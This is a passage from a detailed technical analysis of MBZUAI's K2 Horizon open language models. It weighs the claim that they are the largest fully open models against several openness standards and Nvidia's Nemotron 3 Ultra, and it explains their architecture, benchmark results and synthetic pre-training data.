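K2 Horizon is not the largest by parameter count alone. Its flagship has about 379B parameters, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released three months earlier, in June 2026, along with much of its training data, has 550B. MBZUAI's claim can therefore be true only if "fully open" is defined in a way that includes K2 Horizon and excludes Nemotron 3 Ultra. The best candidate is the definition written by the LLM360 project, from which IFM's models descend, but K2 Horizon meets even that only on a lenient reading.

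### Four standards of openness

LLM360's standard is the oldest of the four. In 2023, Liu and colleagues called on developers to publish their pre-training data, training code, settings and logs, and every saved checkpoint. When they compared earlier releases, they accepted either the data or scripts for rebuilding it. In the 2025 paper on K2-65B, Liu and colleagues went further by publishing the training text in the order used to train the model, adding the fine-tuning data, and promising "no hidden components or untold secrets".

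The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights and the complete code for training and data processing. As BigDATAwire (2024) reported, they do not have to release the training data, but they must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

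The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter on one point, requiring developers to share any data that others may legally copy and pass on. Developers need only explain where to get public data that they cannot redistribute and data that is for sale. A detailed description is enough for data that nobody can share, such as medical records.

OSI chose this compromise partly for legal reasons. All Things Open gives the example of EU copyright exceptions that let developers train on copyrighted text but not republish it. Requiring all data to be public would exclude models trained this way. Critics reply that the result is no longer open source. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, argued in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that the term should apply only if the training data is freely available to everyone.

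*The Model Openness Framework* (White and colleagues, 2024) defines three classes of openness. Class III covers the finished model and its basic documentation, and Class II adds the training code and tests. Only Class I, "Open Science", requires the raw training datasets and a series of checkpoints. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends the framework as a common vocabulary for degrees of openness and reports that the OECD has adopted it as a reference.

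The European Union's AI Act requires the least. It exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but they can keep the data itself private. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

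### How K2 Horizon measures up

| Standard | Requirement | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| LLM360, 2023 | Training code, settings and logs | Met |
| | Pre-training data, or scripts to rebuild it | Mostly met |
| | All saved checkpoints, including optimizer states | Partly met |
| LLM360, 2025 | Training text in its original order | Not met |
| | Fine-tuning data | Not met (IFM offers pipelines) |
| OSI | Weights and code under approved terms | Met |
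| | Complete description of all data | Nearly met |
| | Release of all data that is legal to share | Probably not met |
| Model Openness Framework, Class I | Research paper and series of checkpoints | Met |
| | Raw training datasets | Partly met |
| EU AI Act exemption | Free licence; public weights and architecture | Met |
| | No more than 10²⁵ operations | Met, by estimate |

The K2 Team writes that the release follows the LLM360 definition, but its summary of that definition mentions only pre-training data and leaves out the fine-tuning data that LLM360 published with K2-65B. The order of the text is also missing, but the team shuffled its web documents with fixed random seeds, so someone with the same files and configuration could repeat that part of the shuffle.

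The checkpoints are incomplete too. While dealing with one loss spike, the K2 Team restarted the flagship from checkpoints at steps 199,500 and 200,000. It evidently saved one at least every 500 steps for a while, but it published only 68 for the whole run. Storage is a likely reason, as it was for K2-65B. The inventory does not list optimizer states, the running averages that training keeps alongside the weights. Without them, a researcher can continue training from a checkpoint but cannot resume exactly where IFM left off.

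Under OSI's standard, the main problem is the text for mid-training and post-training. IFM's own pipelines produced about three quarters of the trajectories in that text. IFM can probably share much of this material legally, and if so, OSI's explanation of its definition requires it to, which makes K2 Horizon's case under that explanation weak. The wording of the definition is less strict, and K2 Horizon has a good case under it because the pipelines and their documentation might be enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent model.

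OSI does not certify individual models, so it will not settle the question. Volunteers did test the definition on existing models. LLM360's first two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, passed, as did EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed.

For the AI Act, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. The flagship read about 17.0T tokens in pre-training and mid-training, which gives

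6 × 23.6 billion × 17.0 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a quarter of the threshold. IFM could also write the required summary easily, because the K2 Team already names most of its sources. But a developer with entirely private data can qualify for the same exemption, so qualifying is no evidence that a model is fully open.

All of this describes the release as of November. On launch day, IFM had promised but not yet released the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, so K2 Horizon was an open-weight release under every standard except the AI Act's.

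### Larger than what?

MBZUAI called K2 Horizon the "world's largest fully open AI models in history" in its headline, but the largest fully open model *release* in the text below. Combs (2026) used the headline's version in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, but put "fully open" in quotation marks.

The table compares the flagship with the best-known models whose developers publish training data. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, Apertus from a group of Swiss public institutions, and Marin from a project led by Stanford researchers.

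| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training data published | Licence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 55B | Most pre-training data, some of it only on approval; much post-training data | OpenMDW 1.1 | June 2026 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 379B | 24B | IFM's own pre-training data; names of other sources; pipelines for later stages | Apache 2.0 | September 2026 |
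| K2-V2 | 70B | 70B | Main web corpus, mid-training and fine-tuning data | Apache 2.0 | December 2025 |
| Apertus 70B | 70B | 70B | Scripts to rebuild the data from public sources | Apache 2.0 | September 2025 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32B | 32B | Data for every stage | Apache 2.0 | November 2025 |
| Marin 32B | 32B | 32B | Datasets and records of experiments | Apache 2.0 | 2025 |

The flagship is more than five times the size of every other model in the table except Nvidia's. K2-V2 and Apertus use more computation per token, however, because they are dense and use about three times as many parameters for each token as K2 Horizon does. If a developer has released a larger fully open model since September, K2 Horizon is no longer the largest, but that would not affect whether MBZUAI's claim was accurate when it was made.

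K2 Horizon is not the largest even with all six models counted together. They have about 467B parameters in total, fewer than Nemotron 3 Ultra has alone. K2 Horizon also does not have the most models or checkpoints. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, notes that EleutherAI's Pythia release had 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 in all. K2 Horizon has 380 checkpoints, although most are far larger than Pythia's.

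Developers who keep their training data private have released much larger models. According to Nvidia (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6T parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 1T and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 has 744B. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is also open-weight, with unpublished training data. K2 Horizon's flagship is less than a quarter the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is the largest only among fully open models.

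### Nemotron 3 Ultra

In the abstract of its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia promises the model's checkpoints "along with the training data and recipe", but on its developer blog it refers more cautiously to "much of the training data pipeline".

Nvidia gives the most detail in the model card, where it counts 226 training datasets. The main pre-training collections it has published add up to about 12T tokens. Users have to apply for access to most of the code, mathematics and multilingual data. The card also lists 14 private datasets. Five belong to other companies, including a set of HackerRank programming problems, and nine are Nvidia's own, including puzzles and coding tasks for reinforcement learning. For some datasets, Nvidia lists the model that generated the text as "undisclosed".

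Nvidia has published more than IFM from the later stages of training. It released large parts of its fine-tuning data and many of its reinforcement-learning environments, while IFM released the programs that made its equivalents. But IFM does not require approval for access to its datasets, and it published checkpoints from throughout training. Nvidia's list of released checkpoints has the base model, the finished model, a compressed version and a model used to score answers, but nothing from partway through pre-training.

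Nvidia's published datasets also supplied about 7.5T tokens of the text that the K2 Team gathered to pre-train K2 Horizon. Yet the K2 Team lists Nemotron 3 Ultra among rival "open-weight models", the same label it gives to models with no published data. If Nvidia's model is only open-weight, MBZUAI's claim holds. But that label is hard to defend for a model with this much published data, unless full openness requires intermediate checkpoints.

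| Standard | Does K2 Horizon qualify? | Does Nemotron 3 Ultra qualify? | Is K2 Horizon the largest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act exemption | Yes | Probably | No |
| Model Openness Framework, Class II | Yes | Probably | No |
| OSI definition | Probably | Possibly | Unclear |
| LLM360, 2023, read leniently | Yes | No, for lack of intermediate checkpoints | Yes, among these models |
| LLM360, 2025 | No | No | No |
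| Model Openness Framework, Class I, read strictly | No | No | No |

The lenient reading accepts links to other publishers' datasets instead of copies, and some checkpoints instead of all of them. Both concessions seem reasonable for a model of this size, so the claim is defensible, but MBZUAI should have stated which standard it was using. Under LLM360's stricter 2025 practice, K2-65B has a stronger case for being fully open than K2 Horizon, because K2-65B's developers published the exact sequence of its training data.

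### Teacher models with closed data

A deeper objection is that researchers could not trace all of the training text to its original sources, even if IFM published every file it has. About 10T tokens of the pre-training text are synthetic, and much of that text was generated by open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whose developers have not published their training data. If K2 Horizon repeated a false statement about history, a researcher might trace it to a passage generated by GPT-OSS, but could not find the source in GPT-OSS's own training data.

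In internal audits of its synthetic data, Nvidia found that some teacher models occasionally wrote text that favored particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It used keyword filters to remove the examples it could identify. A model trained on the unfiltered text might have learned the same slant.

Closed teachers also make benchmark scores harder to trust. The K2 Team searched its training data for passages that shared wording with test questions, but acknowledges that the search would miss paraphrases. A teacher trained on a test question could pass on the solution in different words. An outsider could search IFM's data for such a passage, but could not check whether the teacher had been trained on the question.

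The best reply is that people can read the text the teacher models generated. IFM trained K2 Horizon from scratch, so during pre-training the teachers could influence it only through that text. IFM has published almost all of the synthetic text it made for that stage. Someone worried about political slant can search it, remove the suspect passages and train a small model on the rest. Nvidia's audit supports both this reply and the objection, because Nvidia's staff found the slant without access to the teachers' training data.

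The reply has limits, because nobody can read trillions of tokens and a search mostly finds what the searcher already suspects. Omissions are even harder to find. If a teacher model consistently avoids a subject, no passage shows this, and readers may not notice the gap.

The reply is also much weaker for the later stages of training. The K2 Team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write tasks and agent trajectories for fine-tuning, and IFM has not published the resulting data. An outsider who reran the pipelines would get only text similar to that data. IFM could largely fix this by publishing the trajectories.

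None of this strengthens Nvidia's claim relative to IFM's, because Nvidia also used Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models as teachers. For some of its search data it used Gemini 3 and GPT-5, whose weights are closed as well. None of the four standards requires a developer to publish a teacher's training data, and a standard that did would exclude both flagships. Amber would be much more likely to qualify, since people wrote most of the web pages, books, papers and code it was trained on, but it has only 6.7B parameters.

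## How do the six models work inside?

All six K2 Horizon models are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. IFM made three changes to it: grouped RMSNorm, which limits how large some numbers inside the network can become; mixture-of-value attention (MoVA); and a softplus gate, which scales the output of attention. The 36B-A4B model uses all three. The 3.7B, 7B and 32B models use only grouped RMSNorm, and the 0.9B model and the flagship use none.

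### One transformer layer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. The list's length, called the model's width, is 4,096 in the 7B model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. Both add their results to that token's list.

Attention multiplies a token's list by each of three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. If the current token is a variable's name in a computer program, attention might give most of the weight to the line that defines the variable, so the average would consist mostly of values from that line.

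Each layer runs this procedure in many heads at once, each with its own queries. All six models have 8 sets of keys and values. The 7B model has 32 query heads, so four heads share each set. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache instead of recomputing them for every new token, and sharing reduces the memory this cache needs.

The model encodes word order by rotating pairs of numbers in each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are. IFM slowed the rotations as it lengthened the context window, to keep distant positions distinguishable.

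The feed-forward network expands the token's list, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the list back to its original width. Without that function, the expansion would achieve little, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by one combined matrix. All six models use a version with three matrices. In the 7B model, these have 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 ≈ 151 million parameters per layer, compared with 42 million for attention.

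| Model | Layers | Width | Query heads | Inner width of feed-forward network | Normalization groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 | 32 | 5,120 | 1 |
| 3.7B | 36 | 2,560 | 32 | 10,240 | 2 |
| 7B | 36 | 4,096 | 32 | 12,288 | 4 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 64 | 26,624 | 4 |
| 36B-A4B | 48 | 2,560 | 32 | 768 per expert | 2 |
| 375B-A23B | 61 | 6,144 | 48 | 1,792 per expert | 1 |

The K2 Team took the number of layers, the width and the number of heads for its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models from Alibaba's Qwen3 models of similar size. It copied only these dimensions, not the weights.

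### Layers with experts

In the flagship and the 36B-A4B model, the experts are small feed-forward networks that replace the single large one in every layer after the third. The router uses the token's list to score each expert, then picks the eight best and gives each a weight. The layer adds up their outputs using these weights, then adds the output of the shared expert, which processes every token. The router picks from 192 experts in the flagship and 100 in the 36B-A4B model.

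Each of the flagship's experts has 3 × 6,144 × 1,792 ≈ 33 million parameters. Each expert layer stores 193 of them (6.4 billion parameters) but uses only nine (about 300 million) for each token. Across 58 such layers, the experts make up about 370 billion of the flagship's 376 billion backbone parameters. The nine active experts have a combined inner width of 16,128, almost the same as the 16,384 of the ordinary networks in the first three layers, so every layer does a similar amount of computation per token.

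### Grouped RMSNorm

The numbers in a token's list can grow as one layer after another adds to them. Transformers therefore rescale the list, usually before each attention and feed-forward step. The most common method is RMSNorm, which divides every number by the root mean square of the whole list. For a list of n numbers,

yᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n).

Zhang and Sennrich found in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) that this worked about as well as an older method that also subtracted the average, and that it ran 7% to 64% faster.

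After rescaling, a typical number has a size of about 1, but a single number can be much larger. The sum of squares is at least xᵢ², so the divisor is at least |xᵢ|/√n, and yᵢ cannot be larger than √n. It gets close to that limit when xᵢ is much larger than all the other numbers. The limit grows with the width and is 64 for a width of 4,096. The K2 Team was concerned that such large outputs could destabilize the training of wide models.

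Grouped RMSNorm splits the list into k equal groups and applies the formula to each group. This lowers the limit to √(n/k). The 7B model has four groups of 1,024 numbers, so its limit is 32 instead of 64. The 3.7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models have groups of 1,280, which gives a limit of about 36. These limits apply before a learned scaling, which the K2 Team leaves out of its formula for simplicity.

Suppose that one of 4,096 numbers is 1,000 and the rest are all 1. Ordinary RMSNorm turns the outlier into about 64 and every other number into about 0.06. With four groups, the outlier becomes about 32 and the other numbers in its group shrink to about 0.03, but the 3,072 numbers in the other groups stay at 1. Grouping therefore also protects most of the list from a single outlier. However, it removes information about how large the numbers in one group were relative to those in another, so the next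 step can't use it.

It is unclear how much this helped. The K2 Team writes that grouping "substantially improves training stability" but does not describe two runs that differ only in grouping. It also lists the method as a feature of the whole family, although the 0.9B model and the flagship have a single group, which is ordinary RMSNorm. The flagship is the widest model, with a limit of 78, so it had the most to gain from grouping. Comparing the six training runs does not settle the question either, because IFM had to go back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times with the ungrouped flagship, 43 times with the grouped 7B model and 3 times with the ungrouped 0.9B model.

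*Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) had already defined a "Group RMSnorm" for a different purpose. Other developers have handled outliers differently. For example, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an unrelated 688B model with a gate immediately after RMSNorm.

### Mixture-of-value attention

Ordinary attention uses the same value matrix for every token. In the 36B-A4B model, a router chooses from 64 value experts instead:

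1. The router scores the 64 experts from the token's list x, picks four, and gives them weights p₁ to p₄.
2. Each chosen expert multiplies x by its own matrix W. The result has 1,024 numbers, 128 for each of the eight sets of keys and values.
3. The layer applies a function called SiLU to every number. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero.
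4. The layer adds up the four results, using the weights, to get the token's value v.

As a formula,

v = p₁·SiLU(xW₁) + p₂·SiLU(xW₂) + p₃·SiLU(xW₃) + p₄·SiLU(xW₄).

Attention then averages the values in the usual way.

Without SiLU, the formula would simplify to

v = x(p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + p₃W₃ + p₄W₄),

so the four experts would amount to a single matrix that blends them. The blend would still differ between tokens, because the router's weights do, but nothing else about the calculation would be non-linear. Feed-forward experts do not need this extra step because they already contain a non-linear function.

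Another reason to want a non-linear step here is that ordinary attention has only a linear step, averaging, between the value matrix and the output matrix. The two matrices therefore act as one combined matrix, which is limited because everything has to pass through the 128 numbers of a head. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that a non-linear step between the two makes the pair more expressive. But when they added SiLU alone to a 15B mixture-of-experts model, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) fell only from 6.03 to 5.98. They applied SiLU after the averaging, whereas MoVA applies it before, so the result is only a hint that SiLU contributes little by itself.

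MoVA does not enlarge the cache. A token's value depends only on that token's own list, so the model can mix the four results once and store only the mixture, which has 1,024 numbers like an ordinary value. If the choice of experts depended on later tokens, the model might need several versions of each earlier value. Csordás, Piękos and colleagues (2023) rejected such a design for this reason in *SwitchHead*.

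The increase in parameters is larger. Each value expert has 2,560 × 1,024 ≈ 2.6 million parameters. A layer stores 64 of them, or 168 million parameters, and uses four, or 10.5 million. The model's parameter count matches the K2 Team's total exactly if the 45 layers with feed-forward experts also have MoVA and the first three have an ordinary value matrix. In that case, value experts make up about 7.5B of the model's 36.2B backbone parameters.

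MoVA also needs some extra computation, contrary to what MBZUAI said at launch. Using four value matrices instead of one in 45 layers adds about 0.35B active parameters, or about 8% of the model's 4.67B.

### Earlier evidence on value experts

SwitchHead is the closest forerunner of MoVA, and *MoEUT* (2024) later reused its design. In SwitchHead, each head has its own pool of value experts, which are purely linear, and its own pool of output experts. Csordás and colleagues tested the two kinds separately in models with 47 million parameters:

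| Model | Heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 2 | 12.74 |
| Value experts only | 2 | 12.45 |
| Ordinary attention | 10 | 12.31 |
| Output experts only | 2 | 12.30 |
| Value and output experts | 2 | 12.27 |

Value experts helped when they were the only change, but output experts helped more, and adding value experts to output experts made little difference. The K2 Team does not discuss output experts in its account of MoVA, so it is unclear why IFM chose value experts alone. The models in this test were tiny, though, and all had the same total number of parameters, whereas IFM used MoVA to add parameters.

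Qiu and colleagues found that SwitchHead kept a substantial part of its advantage even with a single expert per head. In that case the router has nothing to choose between and can only scale the value down, so some of SwitchHead's benefit probably comes from this scaling and not from having different experts. MoVA normalizes its weights, so its router cannot scale down the whole value in the same way, but the 36B-A4B model has a separate gate that scales the output of attention.

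### The softplus gate

The gate multiplies each number in attention's output by a factor that depends on the current token:

gated output = attention output × φ(xW + b).

Here x is the token's list, W and b are learned, and φ is a function that converts xW + b into a suitable factor. A common choice for φ is the sigmoid, whose output is always between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid gate can shrink attention's output but never enlarge it. At the start of training, xW + b is close to 0 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the gate begins by halving the output.

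IFM used the softplus function instead:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)).

The gate's output is always positive and has no upper limit. At z = 0 it equals (log 2)/β, so setting β = log 2 makes the gate start at 1, and attention initially works as if it had no gate. With this β the formula simplifies to log₂(1 + 2ᶻ). An input of 3 gives a factor of about 3.2, and an input of −3 gives about 0.17.

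The K2 Team justifies the choice with a theorem from *Mega* (2022) that a single attention head with a gate can be as expressive as several heads without one. This requires the gate to match the ratio between the two outputs, which can be greater than 1. The argument is not very strong, because the ratio can also be negative, which softplus cannot produce, and the 36B-A4B model already has 32 heads. The sigmoid's upper limit also may not matter much in practice, because the output matrix comes after the gate and can learn larger weights to compensate.

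The available experiments do not favor amplification. In the 15B model that Qiu and colleagues tested, a sigmoid gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. A gate using SiLU, which also has no upper limit, lowered it only to 5.82. The sigmoid gate's average factor was 0.12, and when the researchers kept every factor above 0.5, perplexity rose to 5.90. This suggests that a gate helps mainly by shutting out irrelevant information. Softplus can do that too, but Qiu and colleagues did not report comparing it directly with sigmoid.

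A gate may also have made training more stable. Qiu and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated loss spikes in a 1.7B dense model. IFM's 36B-A4B model had 33 spikes in pre-training, the fewest of the six. The 3.7B model, which has the same width and used the same peak learning rate and batches, had 226. The two models differ in other ways, so the gate is only one possible explanation. The gate accounts for about 0.5B of the 36B-A4B model's active parameters, slightly more than the active value experts.

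### How close the 36B-A4B model comes to the dense 32B

The main evidence for the 36B-A4B model's design is a comparison with IFM's dense 32B model. IFM trained both on the same 21.9T tokens, with the same batch size and number of steps. The 36B-A4B model uses about one-seventh as many parameters per token, yet its loss stayed only slightly higher than the 32B's. At the end of pre-training, it scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) and HumanEval (programming).

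The training settings were not quite the same for every model, although the K2 Team calls them "identical". IFM used lower peak learning rates for models with more active parameters, so the rate was 0.0004 for the 36B-A4B model and 0.00015 for the 32B. IFM also trained the models on the text in different orders.

The gap narrowed in mid-training. By the end of that stage, the 36B-A4B model was ahead on three of eight benchmarks and no more than 2.4 points behind on the other five. The table shows the final scores, in percent, and those of two Alibaba models.

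| Benchmark | 36B-A4B | 32B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 26.8 | 24.1 | 9.3 | 48.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 44.9 | 79.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 38.9 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 44.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.2 | 25.2 | 22.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.8 | 82.8 | 84.1 | 90.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
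| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 66.3 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 18.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 69.2 | 69.7 | 49.5 | 69.7 |

The 36B-A4B model leads the 32B on three measures, ties on one and trails on five. The largest gap is 4 points, on Terminal-Bench. The 32B therefore offers most users little extra, and it needs far more computation per token.

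The comparison does not show how much of this is due to MoVA. The 36B-A4B model also has feed-forward experts, a softplus gate, fewer layers and half the width. Models with feed-forward experts and ordinary attention save computation too, so IFM might have achieved much of this without MoVA. In its description of the architecture, the K2 Team reports no experiment that adds or removes only MoVA or only the gate.

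Comparing the 36B-A4B model with the 3.7B removes some of these differences, because the two have the same width, number of heads and learning rate, and were trained on identical batches. The 36B-A4B model has 24% more active parameters, and after mid-training it scored 79.5% on MMLU-Pro and 81.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 73.0% and 73.3% for the 3.7B. But it also has 12 more layers, the gate and both kinds of experts, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of MoVA either.

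A better test would compare MoVA with extra feed-forward experts that have the same number of parameters. In each layer, the 63 additional value matrices have exactly as many parameters as 28 feed-forward experts, so researchers could train one model with MoVA and 100 feed-forward experts, and another with ordinary attention and 128. (IFM may have made this trade to reach the unusual number 100, since 128 is a common choice.) The test would not require 22T tokens. Qiu and colleagues trained most of their 15B variants on 400 billion tokens, which was enough to reveal differences between gates.

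### Compared with other developers' models

The 36B-A4B model does well for its size. It beats Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has similar numbers of total and active parameters, on six of the nine measures, ties on one and loses on two. It also beats Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, about 15 times as large, on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, but trails on the other seven. IFM published the same scores for the 36B-A4B in September, in *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*, and took the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis.

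The 32B has improved a great deal since its unfinished September version, which scored 36.6% on Terminal-Bench. It still trails the smaller Qwen3.8-27B on seven of the nine measures and scores only half as high on τ³-Banking. So although the 36B-A4B nearly matches the 32B, IFM's own dense model, it doesn't match the best dense model of about that size.

Both IFM models answer relatively few factual questions correctly, but they are fairly good at declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Muse Glimmer 30B, another dense model, answered 27.0% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 18.2% for the 32B. But it declined to answer only 18.1% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 69.7% for the 32B.

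## What were the models trained on?

IFM pre-trained four of the models on the same corpus of 21.9T tokens, the flagship on 15.1T, and the 0.9B model on 5.0T. About 10T of the 21.9T tokens are synthetic, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated most of those. IFM checked very little of the synthetic text for correctness. It also chose the proportions of the data mixture based on a forecast that contradicted its best measured result. Both decisions are defensible, but IFM has not published an experiment testing either.

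### Web text, code and other languages

Based on the K2 Team's description, an estimated 33% of the mixture used for the four models was web text, 16% synthetic text on many subjects, 15% mathematics, 13% ordinary source code, 12% synthetic programming text, 7% text in languages other than English, and 4% instructions with answers.

IFM built the web text from TxT360, the corpus used to train K2-V2, and two more web crawls, ClueWeb and HPLT. Three classifiers rated 7.75 billion documents for quality, and IFM ranked each document by its highest rating, so a good page could still rank high if one classifier rated it poorly. About 1.9 trillion of the 6.75 trillion tokens were in the top two of five tiers.

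IFM added a few questions and answers about the text to the end of the best pages, such as how often the letter "g" occurs or which words appear exactly three times. A program computed the answers without using any GPU time. The letter and word counts are exact. The K2 Team says the same of every answer, but those about the most frequent verbs, people or places can be wrong, because the program relied on a small language-analysis model that can mislabel words.

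The rest of the web text came from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, and about three quarters of that is synthetic too: rephrased pages, translations into English, and questions and answers based on pages. The 10T figure seems to exclude this text, because the mathematics, programming, instruction and general synthetic text already add up to about 10T tokens, or 47% of the mixture. IFM had about 4T tokens of Nvidia's synthetic web text available. If it used all of them once, models wrote nearly two thirds of the pre-training text.

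The non-English text covers 17 languages very unevenly. Of the 1.86T tokens that IFM prepared, 753B are French and 512B are Arabic, while Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino together account for 17B.

### The tokenizer

IFM trained its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, using byte-pair encoding, a standard method that starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Words common in the sample become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. A language with little text in the sample therefore needs more tokens per sentence, which makes it slower to process and fills the context window sooner.

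This is why IFM gave Arabic a much larger share of the tokenizer's sample (nearly a quarter) than of the pre-training text (probably only about 2%). The 25.2 GB sample included 9.9 GB of English, 5.9 GB of Arabic and 4.2 GB of code and structured text. IFM also added more Python and JSON (a data format that agents often use to call tools) after finding that its first tokenizer handled them less efficiently than other open models' tokenizers did.

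The 0.9B model has a smaller vocabulary, so the same text becomes more tokens. Its 5.0T training tokens therefore contain less text than 5.0T tokens would for the other models.

### What the teacher models wrote

The table lists the main kinds of synthetic text that IFM made for pre-training.

| Text | Teacher model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | Qwen3-32B | 800B |
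| Worked solutions to the same problems | GPT-OSS-120B | 424B |
| Qwen3's solutions rewritten as study guides | GPT-OSS-120B | 566B |
| Qwen3's solutions rewritten as conversations | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5T |
| Tutoring dialogues | GPT-OSS-120B in both roles | 38B |
| Programming tasks with reasoning and solution | GPT-OSS-120B | 761B |
| Programming tasks with solution only | GPT-OSS-120B | 790B |
| Texts based on retrieved documents | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.18T |
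| Answers to instructions with checkable requirements | GPT-OSS-120B | 44B |
| K2-V2's fine-tuning conversations as plain text | Mostly GPT-OSS-120B | 80B |

GPT-OSS-120B wrote about nine tenths of this text.

The K2 Team says it made this reasoning data because the web contains little explicit reasoning. People publish finished proofs and programs, but seldom the false starts that led to them. The team expects a model that has already seen such reasoning to gain more from post-training. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea by pre-training 8B models on 1T tokens each, either with 20% reasoning data or with none. After the same post-training, the models that had seen reasoning early led by 19% on expert-level benchmarks, and extra fine-tuning did not let the other model catch up. The effect may be smaller in small models. *It's All Training*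 (2026) removed the reasoning from the synthetic text used to train a 600M model, and the model's accuracy on open-ended questions fell only from 24.3% to 22.0%.

**Mathematics.** IFM began with about 250 million distinct problems. Programs generated more than 80% of them from templates, for example by changing the numbers in a question, and the K2 Team acknowledges that their diversity and quality could be much better. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B each wrote solutions containing their reasoning and an answer, and IFM discarded any that were unfinished after 15,500 tokens.

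Most of the problems with the longest solutions involved testing whether a large number was prime or finding its prime factors. The team had expected these to be the hardest problems. Questions about primes were only 4% of the collection but caused 59% of Qwen3's unfinished solutions and 70% of GPT-OSS's.

For the tutoring dialogues, one copy of GPT-OSS-120B played a student who saw only the problem, and another played a teacher who also had the answer but was told never to reveal it. If an attempt was wrong, the teacher was supposed to ask a question that pointed toward the mistake. IFM wanted examples of a solver responding to feedback, so it chose problems with long solutions and removed the ones about primes, but the teacher still accepted the student's first attempt in roughly 50–80% of the dialogues. Teachers set to reason less produced more back-and-forth, but the K2 Team has not checked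 whether they were catching real mistakes or rejecting correct answers. The dialogues total 38B tokens, a tiny part of the corpus.

**Programming.** IFM had no comparable collection of programming problems, so GPT-OSS-120B had to invent them. A model asked for a programming problem over and over tends to produce similar ones. IFM therefore varied each request with what it calls diversity knobs, which are separate attributes of the request that a program sets at random:

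1. The program picked one of 1,304 known algorithms or data structures, such as a method for finding the shortest path through a network.
2. It added 20–30 lines of real Python code as inspiration for the setting and style.
3. It set the knobs. These included the difficulty, how precisely to state the task, one of 90 subject areas, and 12 on/off choices such as whether to include starter code.

The 12 on/off choices have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and multiplying by the 90 subject areas gives 368,640. All the settings together have 50.3 million combinations, or about 66 billion when combined with the 1,304 algorithms.

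IFM went through 57 million Python files five times, requesting one task per file each time, and kept 259 million tasks. That is about 200,000 tasks for each algorithm, so the 66 billion combinations exaggerate the variety. Two requests that differ only in whether to include starter code could easily produce much the same task. The wording is better evidence of variety, since two tasks about the same algorithm share on average only 1% of their five-word sequences. The teacher model still ended 73% of the tasks with "Good luck!", which IFM removed.

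**Texts based on retrieved documents.** The largest set starts with questions from Quora and from Natural Questions, a public collection. A model wrote five deeper follow-up questions for each, about 6 million in all. IFM's search engine, Search360, found eight relevant documents per question, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote a text that had to draw on them. Each prompt specified a type of text, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan, a project plan with risks, or an argument from first principles.

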